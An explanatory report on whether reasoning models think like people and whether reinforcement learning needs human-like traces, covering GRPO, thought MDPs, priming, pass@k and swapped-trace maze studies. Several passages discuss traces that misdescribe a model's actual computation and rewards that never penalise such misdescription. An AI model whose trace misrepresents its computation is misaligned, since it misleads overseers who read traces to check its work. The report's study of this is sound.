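# Do language models reason as people think, and does reinforcement learning need them to?

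## What is being compared: human thought, written reasoning and a model's computation

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Since late 2024, developers have trained such models to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The result reads much like a person thinking aloud, with phrases such as "okay" and "let me check". This report asks whether the models reason as people think, and whether reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of their skill in mathematics and programming, needs them to. Both questions are ambiguous because "reasoning" can refer to text on a page, a computation in a network or a process in someone's head.

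*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) printed a person's solution to a short problem beside several by language models. The problem asks how much Jeff gets if he and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The person wrote two lines: Brad gets 100/5 = 20 dollars, and Jeff gets 20 × 4 = 80 dollars. A model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) used algebra. It let x stand for Brad's money and 4x for Jeff's, reduced x + 4x = 100 to 5x = 100, found that x is 100/5 = 20 and answered 80.

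Both solutions could pass for a pupil's work and would earn full marks, but the texts don't show how they were produced. The person was a paid contractor told to explain the work as fully as possible, so the two lines are an explanation for a reader and may or may not follow the writer's own thinking. The model wrote "100/5", and a separate calculator program filled in the 20. Cobbe and colleagues had added the calculator because their models so often got sums wrong. The model had also produced a hundred solutions to the problem, and a second model, trained to score solutions, picked this one.

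### Four comparisons

The easiest comparison is between what a person would write and a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer (often called a chain of thought). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 traces in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the right answer to a school word problem. They judged 43 of them equivalent to what a person might have written. This sample makes the model look better than it is because it contains only right answers. Among 50 traces that ended in wrong answers, 27 had major errors of understanding or coherence.

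The comparison also depends on which human text is used. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that published writing mostly preserves the finished product and leaves out the abandoned attempts behind it. A trace can therefore closely resemble a textbook solution but look little like the rough work that came before it.

Faithfulness is how far a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the model's answer, whether or not the trace resembles a person's writing. As a crude example, a model that uses a calculator can write "100/5 = 20" in its trace although the network never did the division. A trace written without a calculator may also misrepresent the computation, and careful reading can't settle whether it does. An investigator has to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes, or look at the activity inside the network.

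When people ask whether a model thinks as we do, they usually mean to compare the model's computation with human mental processes, not the text that each produces. For example, did the contractor see at once that four shares and one share make five, or try 20 and find that it fitted? And did anything in the network correspond to either process?

A verbal report, which is what a person says about their own thinking during a task or afterwards, can also differ from the thinking itself. Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?*, an essay on how psychologists study the mind, that people who think aloud for an experimenter sometimes report what they believe they were doing instead of what they did.

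Someone who argues that a model thinks as a person does because it writes as a person does implicitly assumes that the trace is faithful to the model's computation and that human text is faithful to human thought. If either assumption is false, similar texts are only weak evidence of similar processes. Nor does an odd-looking or unfaithful trace show that the computation behind it is unlike human thought.

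### Likeness, validity and faithfulness

A claim that a model reasons like a person must specify whether it is about the trace, the behaviour (the model's answers and mistakes) or the computation. Human-likeness is also separate from whether the reasoning is good. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and lead logically to the answer, whatever the model did internally. In another attempt at the Jeff and Brad problem, a 175-billion-parameter model reached 5x = 100, then wrote that x is 25 and assigned all 100 dollars to Jeff. The trace is invalid but human-like, since a tired pupil might make the same mistakes. It may also be faithful, meaning that it accurately records a computation that went wrong, but the text alone can't show whether it is.

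Wei and colleagues also found the opposite case, a right answer from bad steps, among the traces they read. In one problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the task is to find how many are left. LaMDA wrote that each third is 12 and then correctly answered 12, without writing out the subtraction of the two groups from 36. Wei and colleagues classified this trace as "correct by chance", and perhaps the model just repeated the last number it had written. But a network that did the subtraction internally would have produced the same invalid trace if it didn't write that step down.

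Validity is the simplest of these properties to check, at least in arithmetic, and it is easy to mistake a high validity score for evidence of the others.

### How models came to write out their reasoning

A language model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its basic training is next-token prediction, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines as predicting the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A model that has had only this training, mostly on text written by people, is called a base model. To write, the program chooses a token from the network's predictions, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each line of a trace becomes input for the lines that follow, so a trace could help a model as scratch paper helps a person, whether or not it describes the computation that produced it.

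Writing out steps helped language models solve problems well before people spoke of reasoning models. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on school math word problems. It solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2 percent when trained to give the answer alone.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without further training. They put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning spelled out, before the question. On the same collection of problems, this raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. Small models wrote fluent but illogical traces and did not benefit. To find out what the added text contributed, the researchers varied the examples. Another model, LaMDA, solved 6.5 percent of the problems with examples that gave no reasoning and 14.3 percent with examples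 that did. When a row of dots replaced the reasoning, or the reasoning came after the answer, the score stayed at about 6 percent. So neither extra length alone nor a reminder of relevant facts produced the gain. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was actually "reasoning". In the same year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no worked examples, was enough to raise scores on a range of arithmetic and logic tasks.

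Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before every answer, followed two years later. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these were the first models trained successfully with reinforcement learning from checked answers. In this method, a program samples whole responses, scores each one by automatically checking only its final answer, and makes high-scoring responses more likely.

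Traces have changed since 2022, when they looked like worked solutions from a schoolbook. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek's ordinary model of the time wrote the poem immediately, while R1 first wrote several paragraphs about bowls, fins and sunlight, including a reminder to avoid clichés and a proposal to "check the rhythm and flow". The natural human counterpart of such a text is a recording of someone thinking aloud, which makes verbal reports relevant to the argument in a way that the solutions of 2022 did not.

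Outsiders now get at most a summary of the leading models' raw traces. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI has kept its traces private since 2024 and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, the company published a "rewritten summary" of its trace, which two human experts had prepared with the help of another OpenAI model. A summary is further removed from the model's computation than the trace is, and it may sound human because of how it was rewritten. Much of what outsiders know about raw traces therefore comes from models that anyone can download and run, such as R1.

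### The same answers and the same procedure

A model and a person who gave the same answer to every problem might still reach those answers in different ways. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining an information-processing system at three levels, and Ku and colleagues apply his scheme to language models. The computational level describes which problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. For Jeff and Brad, the problem is to divide a total in the ratio of four to one. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach its answer, such as counting five shares, solving for x, or guessing and checking. The implementation level describes how the system physically carries out those steps, in nerve cells or in the weights and units of an artificial network. A child who adds a column of figures and carries the tens may follow the same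 algorithm as a cash register, though the two have no parts in common.

In Marr's terms, the problem a language model is set in its basic training is predicting text, and arithmetic matters only as far as it helps with that. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in writing. No counting method that children learn at school would favour 30 over 29. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they illustrate how errors can reveal a difference in procedure that correct answers would not.

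Pylyshyn drew a related distinction for theories of the mind. A theory is weakly equivalent to people if it accounts only for the answers they give, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm to get them. His example was arithmetic. Computers add and multiply with binary operations that schools don't teach, so a computer that always gave the same answers as people wouldn't show how people do arithmetic. In the full sense, strong equivalence also requires the same functional architecture, which is what a system can do in a single step and how it stores and retrieves information.

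To establish that from outside, Pylyshyn recommends looking for partial results along the way and for patterns in timing. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few letters and then press a button to show whether a test letter was among them. Their response times grew steadily with the number of letters memorised, and at the same rate whether or not the test letter was in the set. That pattern fits a search that checks every item in turn, even after finding a match. The participants did not notice themselves searching, and psychologists still disagree about the details.

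A claim that a model does or does not follow a human procedure means little until its author has chosen how finely to describe the steps. Described coarsely, the contractor and the model did the same thing to Jeff and Brad's money, since both divided 100 by five. Described more finely, one of them went through an equation and the other did not. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's 1984 book on computation and the mind, treats choosing the right level of detail as one of the hardest problems facing theorists. If the basic steps are too large, the real problem-solving may be hidden inside one of them, and if they are too small, it is hard to see the plan that connects them.

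A model that predicts human behaviour closely may still not think as people do. Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million choices by people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts what people will do in unfamiliar tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use their meaning. Richardson and colleagues class it as weakly equivalent to human cognition at most. They also think Pylyshyn's standard for strong equivalence is neither attainable nor desirable for AI. They rename that standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of problem-solving, such as trial and revision. Two writers who disagree about strong equivalence may therefore only be using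 different definitions.

Three positions on reasoning models differ on this gap between giving the same answers and using the same procedure. The first is that reinforcement learning needs only text that resembles human reasoning, because reward will strengthen whatever text leads to right answers. The second is that the training works, but for reasons unrelated to that resemblance. The third is that a system that simulates reasoning well enough is reasoning, whatever its underlying computation.

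## The argument that reinforcement learning needs only a likeness of human reasoning

Researchers have published the parts of this argument separately, but no single text sets out the whole. The argument starts from the claim that training on human text teaches a base model to write text that looks like reasoning. The model's traces vary when it attempts a problem several times, and reinforcement learning from checked answers makes traces like those that end in the right answer more likely. Nobody compares the traces with human thought at any stage. The argument concludes that training can succeed with traces that only read like human reasoning, whether or not the model's computation resembles human thought.

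### From human text to rewarded traces

Base models write this way even before reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,048 attempts by a base model at the hardest problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Some of the correct attempts were long and included reflection on earlier steps. Such habits can be rare at first. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, used the word "Wait" 0.3 times per response on average before reinforcement learning and 5.7 times after it.

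DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, with no worked solutions to imitate first. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on both models, a program sampled 16 responses to each question and rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek placed no other constraint on the reasoning because it hypothesized that human-defined patterns might limit what the model would try. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its traces grew longer, with more checking and more attempts at other approaches.

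Hanna and Corrado (2025) make the most direct claim that resemblance plays no part in the reward. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, they grant that the text looks like the thoughts a person might have about the question, but say that it arises "solely as subservient to reward maximization".

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 study of chain-of-thought prompting, argues in his essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that a model should imitate human-written reasoning only until it can make reasonable attempts of its own. Without that imitation, it would never solve anything and so never earn a reward. Afterwards, he thinks it should learn only from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's and copying human solutions makes poor use of them. He says it is well accepted that reinforcement learning works better than training on human-written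 solutions for school word problems, for example. The essay is mostly advice about how to live and gives no figures, but it does make clear that the argument for a likeness to human reasoning applies only at the start and gives no reason to preserve it. DeepSeek did return to imitation for R1, using thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, but mainly because people found R1-Zero's traces hard to read.

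### How the update works

The argument holds only if training makes the model more likely to produce whatever text leads to right answers. DeepSeek trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well a response is likely to do. GRPO does without the second network and instead compares each response with others to the same question.

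Suppose a model makes four attempts at the problem in which Jeff gets four times as much of 100 dollars as Brad.

| Attempt | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divides 100 into five shares of 20 and gives Jeff four | 80 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Divides 100 by four | 25 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Correctly reaches 5x = 100, then writes that x is 25 and gives Jeff everything | 100 | 0 | −1 |
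| 4 | Asserts for no reason that Brad always gets 20, and subtracts | 80 | 1 | +1 |

The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5. Each lies 0.5 away from it, so their standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO converts each reward r into an "advantage" A:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

A right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. In the fourth attempt, the unsupported claim about Brad gets the same +1 as the correct subtraction after it. In the third, the correct equation gets −1 along with the mistake.

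Over many problems these accidents tend to average out, since correct equations lead to right answers more often than groundless claims do. But reinforcement learning favors a piece of text only for tending to appear in responses with right answers. It doesn't penalize a step that misdescribes the model's computation if the responses that contain it succeed.

A correct answer gets more weight when few attempts in its group succeed. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes training with a variant of GRPO that discards such groups. A model must therefore already solve a problem occasionally to learn anything about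 it from this kind of reward.

The program next adjusts the network to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the program sampled the response. If A is positive, raising the token's probability increases the total, and if A is negative, lowering it does. The clip limits how far this goes in one update. With ε at 0.2, the example value in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, raising the probability of a token in a successful response from 0.10 increases the total only until the probability reaches 0.12. The clip compares the model only with the version that generated the latest samples, so it doesn't tie the model to human text, and small permitted changes can add up over thousands of updates.

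The last part, βD, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each token,

D = q − ln q − 1

where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If the two agree, D is zero. If the trained model makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, D is about 0.19, and if it makes it a hundred times as likely, D is about 3.6. Since the reference model got its habits largely from human text, this is the only term in the formula that favours staying close to such text.

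The penalty is also optional, and often weak. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set it at 0.001, so even the hundredfold change adds a penalty of only about 0.004, compared with an advantage of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so for most of the run the penalty measured distance from a recent R1-Zero, not from the base model. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration, as does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. Without the penalty, a model may still keep writing like a person for a long time, because training starts from human-like habits and changes them only where a change coincides with more reward.

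### When reward favours a thought

The check covers only the final answer, so it isn't obvious why training should favour writing a trace. Hanna and Corrado address this with a mathematical model that starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an agent that learns by acting. In each state the agent chooses an action, which may bring a reward and may move it to another state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes a reward worth less for every step of delay.

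A thought MDP adds thought states, written τ, and thought actions that change them. A thought action earns no reward and does not change the world, so it can only affect what the agent does next. In a language model, the tokens of the trace are thought actions, and the trace so far is the thought state.

Their example is a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The agent has two thought states. At the start of training, it always walks towards the reward in the good state and away from it in the bad one. Suppose the reward is 1 and the agent is at a position from which it would collect the reward on the fifth step. In the good state, the position has a value (the discounted reward the agent can expect) of 0.9⁴, or 0.656. In the bad state, its value is zero. Switching from the bad state to the good one takes one step, so that thought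 has a value of 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590. A single step towards the reward has no value, because the agent would still be in the bad state and would turn round and walk away again. The agent therefore learns to switch to the good state before walking towards the reward.

Training proceeds here by policy improvement: in every state the agent picks the action that would pay best if it behaved as before from then on. It chooses a thought in state s only if

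γ × v(s, τ′) > the value of every ordinary action in (s, τ)

where τ′ is the thought state that the thought leads to and v is the value of the agent's existing behaviour from there. Hanna and Corrado prove that whenever training replaces an ordinary action with a thought, v(s, τ′) must be greater than v(s, τ). A slight improvement is not enough. With γ at 0.9, the new thought state has to be worth at least 11 percent more than the best ordinary action. Had the agent in the corridor been able to get 0.62 by simply walking on, it would not have stopped for a thought worth 0.590.

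This is why the starting policy determines whether thinking emerges. If both thought states made the agent walk the same way, switching between them would only waste a step. Some thoughts must already lead to better behaviour before the rewards begin. A language model can learn this connection from the many human texts in which worked steps come before a right answer.

In the corridor, the agent eventually stops thinking. Once it has learned to walk directly from the next position along, walking directly from five steps away is worth 0.656, which is more than 0.590. The agent learns to walk directly from positions farther and farther from the goal, and after ten rounds of improvement it no longer thinks at any position. Hanna and Corrado prove that in any thought MDP that meets their assumptions, an optimal policy takes no thought actions. Suppose an optimal policy took k thoughts before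 acting. Its value would be γᵏ times the value of acting in the thought state it finally reached. The agent could do better by taking the same action immediately, so the policy was not optimal.

This proof applies less directly to language models than it might seem. It depends on a discount for every thought, and the GRPO formula has none. It also assumes that the agent can learn to take the best action in any state without preparation. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to produce a hard answer immediately. Writing out steps could then remain useful no matter how long training lasts.

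To see whether language models meet the condition for thinking to emerge, Hanna and Corrado gave eleven of them sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without the running totals written into the prompt. The totals raised accuracy in every model, for example from 5 to 96 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0 to 49 percent in a Llama 2 model of the same size. Because the researchers supplied the totals, the experiment shows that the right steps would help these models, but not how often the models would write them unaided.

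Another of Hanna and Corrado's experiments used thoughts that look nothing like human ones. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained it to imitate a player that headed for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left after a B. They then rewarded it for visiting the lower right corner and afterwards the upper left, a combined task it had never practised. The agent learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. An agent with the same early training but no letters took much longer to learn, and agents without that training learned nothing. The letters were useful because the agent had learned to act on them. If traces work the same way, their likeness to human reasoning matters mainly because language models learned from human text which words lead to which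 continuations.

### Which habits the starting model needs

If the starting policy matters this much, identical training should give different results in different models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with PPO, sampling four responses per problem. Both models scored low at first, but around step 30 Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30 percent.

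Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four behaviours that skilled human problem-solvers also show. Verification is checking a result, and backtracking is giving up an approach that isn't working. Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller steps, and backward chaining is working from the target back to the given numbers. Another language model labelled these behaviours in the traces. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still seldom backtracked.

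To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers "primed" the models with a little extra training on Countdown traces. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these traces to include particular behaviours. After priming with traces that included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much under reinforcement learning as Qwen had. When the traces contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

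Two controls tested whether the priming had only taught Llama to write more. One used empty traces, and the other used traces of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones. Llama's score stayed at 30 to 35 percent with both. In the 2022 prompting experiments, a row of dots had likewise failed to replace written reasoning. Training with an empty trace harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

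The best support for the argument is that priming Llama with traces that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong solutions worked as well as priming it with correct ones. Llama had therefore lacked the habit of checking and backtracking rather than examples of correct arithmetic. Once it had the habit, reinforcement learning could improve its performance.

The priming traces were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried training the model on more general text. They examined 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. They then prepared two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and one with hardly any, both rewritten into the same format of question, thought and answer. They trained Llama on one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen's improvement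 after training on the rich set but improved little after training on the other.

These experiments cover only two small models and one game. They also don't show that any human-sounding text would work. Countdown is a search through possible combinations, and a trace that compares totals and drops failures carries out that search in writing. A trace with the same tone but no connection to the problem might have been useless. Other researchers have tested this by swapping traces between problems.

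The resemblance to human reasoning also changed during training. Early on, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without writing any evaluation, yet still stopped when it reached the target. A reward that depends only on answers does not encourage a model to keep writing out its checks once it can find the answer without doing so.

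### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

One objection accepts all of this but holds that imitation of human text supplied the abilities and reinforcement learning only draws them out. Yue and colleagues argued for this by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 percent at 128 attempts.

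Training can raise a model's average success while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After training, it solves one of them 60 percent of the time and the other never. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 1 to 30 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model would solve each problem with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent, while the trained model could solve only one. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, average success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

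The base models' success does not seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning traces for the hardest school problems that a base model had solved, and 24 of 25 problems had at least one correct trace. They also measured the probability of the base model producing the trained model's traces, and found that these were among the texts it was most likely to write. This second check is weaker evidence because it used only two problems.

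By contrast, a model distilled from R1, meaning that it was trained to imitate R1's traces, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning doesn't. But R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning helped produce the patterns the distilled model learned.

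If Yue and colleagues are right, the claim that training needs only a likeness of human reasoning can still be true, but it depends even more on human text. Their finding is harder to reconcile with the hope, shared by DeepSeek and Wei, that models learning from their own attempts will go beyond what people can show them. The blog post *rl elicits the procedural art of reasoning* (2025) accepts the finding but denies that it makes reinforcement learning trivial. It argues that knowing when to doubt a step, test an example or turn back is a skill, even if the model could already do each of these things.

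Experiments with random rewards raise a different doubt, because they seem to show that checking answers is unnecessary. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the best-known case, the "spurious rewards" study by Rulin Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

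Random rewards should cancel out in GRPO, since every kind of trace gets a positive advantage as often as a negative one. Shao and colleagues attributed the remaining effect to clipping, which takes effect when a token's probability rises to 1.2 times its previous value. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach that limit, but one with probability 0.05 reaches it at 0.06. Clipping may therefore hold back rare tokens more than common ones and make the model's most likely outputs even more likely, which for this model meant reasoning in the style of computer code.

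Others suspect that the model had seen the test during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this on new calculation problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

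Neither explanation seems to cover every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that memorisation can't account for its results, because its training problems do not appear among Qwen's listed sources. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model benefited from spurious rewards on two kinds of task although it almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Their explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

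The dispute is unresolved. Random rewards can apparently bring out a habit that a model already has, but the test on new calculation problems suggests that steady progress on unfamiliar material still requires rewards that depend on whether the answer is right.

Other researchers maintain that reinforcement learning does create new abilities, by combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that getting better at sub-tasks it can already solve lets a model construct long solutions that were absent from the base model. Arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each of ten steps right 20 percent of the time completes all ten about once in ten million attempts. If training raises each step to 90 percent, it completes them 35 percent of the time. None of the steps is new, but the model now often produces a full solution that it would almost never have produced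 before training. Whether to call this a new ability or a sharper old one is partly a choice of words. In practice, the model would have to learn the steps from easier problems, because it would almost never earn a reward on the full one. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices that training had improved. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They generated responses with the base model but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4 percent of tokens. This mixture scored 18.4 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered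 35 percent of the gain.

The mixture also complicates the result from Yue and colleagues. Within 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 percent of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5 percent. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its narrow range of responses suggested. The mixture's lead over the base model could still be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

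Their results count against the idea that human-sounding phrases are enough. They examined the mixture's successful responses to problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and only 2 percent were openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait". In one response, the trained model's "Wait" came just after a total and introduced a check for double counting. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule, whether or not anything needed checking, its score fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent.

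## The objection that the likeness does no work

Forcing a base model to write "Wait" lowered its score, so a human-sounding word does not help by itself. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group accept that writing a reasoning trace improves a model's answers. But they argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) that what the trace means to a human reader may be incidental to the improvement.

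The reward depends only on the final answer, so a passage that reads like good reasoning may be what they call a "fortuitous coincidence". The model may have learned to produce such a passage from the human text in its training data, without the network carrying out the computation the passage describes.

Their best-known example is the word "aha", which DeepSeek's model wrote partway through a problem as if it had just understood something. When a person says "aha", something has already changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no such inner state, since the network's input for the next token differs only by the added word. They are right about the input, but the network does a great deal of computation before it produces the word, and later tokens can draw on the results. Their argument therefore doesn't settle whether "aha" marked a similar change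 in the model.

The objection is narrower than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues mainly ask whether the question and the trace together lead logically to the answer, not whether traces show human-like reasoning, which they consider hard to pin down. They accept that traces can have meaning and deny only that traces must have it. They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model, as opposed to what a user can learn from them. Their argument could therefore succeed completely without showing whether a model's computation resembles human thought. It would still matter for reinforcement learning, because if meaningless traces train a model just as well, the training doesn't need even a likeness of reasoning.

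### Traces borrowed from other mazes

The logic of a trace written in ordinary English is hard to check, because R1 may write pages of ambiguous language about a small problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used traces that a program can check. The task was to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells were walls.

A standard search program called A* ("A star") solves such mazes by keeping an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. Each cell has a score

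f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score off the list, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours to the list. When it closes the goal, it reads off the path.

Suppose the start is at (1, 3), the goal is at (2, 5) and the cells around the start are free. For (1, 4), g is 1 and h is 2, so f is 3. For (0, 3), g is 1 and h is 4, so f is 5. A* therefore explores (1, 4) before (0, 3). The program prints a line for each operation, such as "create 1 4 c1 c2" when it adds the cell (1, 4), and the full printout serves as a reasoning trace.

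The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters on half a million examples, each with a maze, its A* trace and the right path. The networks started from random values and had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, so they had never learned from human writing. To check the traces the networks wrote, the researchers built a validator that replays every operation. It rejects a trace that breaks the format, enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or leads to a different path from the one the network gives as its answer.

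Other networks learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with the search record of a different maze. Another network learned from loop-free mazes and their paths, with no traces. The table shows how the networks did on new mazes of the type they had trained on, before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. A dash means there is no figure.

| Maze type and training traces | Right paths before GRPO | Valid traces among these | Right paths after GRPO | Valid traces among these |
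|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% | 97% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81% | 89.1% | 43% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The strongest evidence for the objection is that swapped traces, which describe the wrong maze, raised accuracy from 10 to 83 percent, slightly more than correct traces did. Swapped traces also did better on some unfamiliar mazes. On cave-like grids, which neither network had trained on, the network trained on random-wall mazes with swapped traces found 95.4 percent of paths, compared with 62.1 percent for the one trained with correct traces. Swapped traces still did better when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall training from different starting values.

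Even the networks trained on correct traces did not always give the path their own traces had found. In about 8 percent of the loop-free network's responses across all the test mazes, the trace obeyed the rules of A* but the network then gave a different path. In another experiment, a network trained on traces of at most 3,500 tokens found only 16.2 percent of the paths on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. About half of those right answers followed an invalid trace. But a single bad line makes a long trace invalid, so an invalid trace may still have contained most of a useful search.

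With a smaller training set of 50,000 loop-free mazes, mixing correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than using either kind alone. Accuracy was between 60 and 65 percent when a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. One possible reason is that a network trained on a mixture can neither rely on its trace nor safely ignore it.

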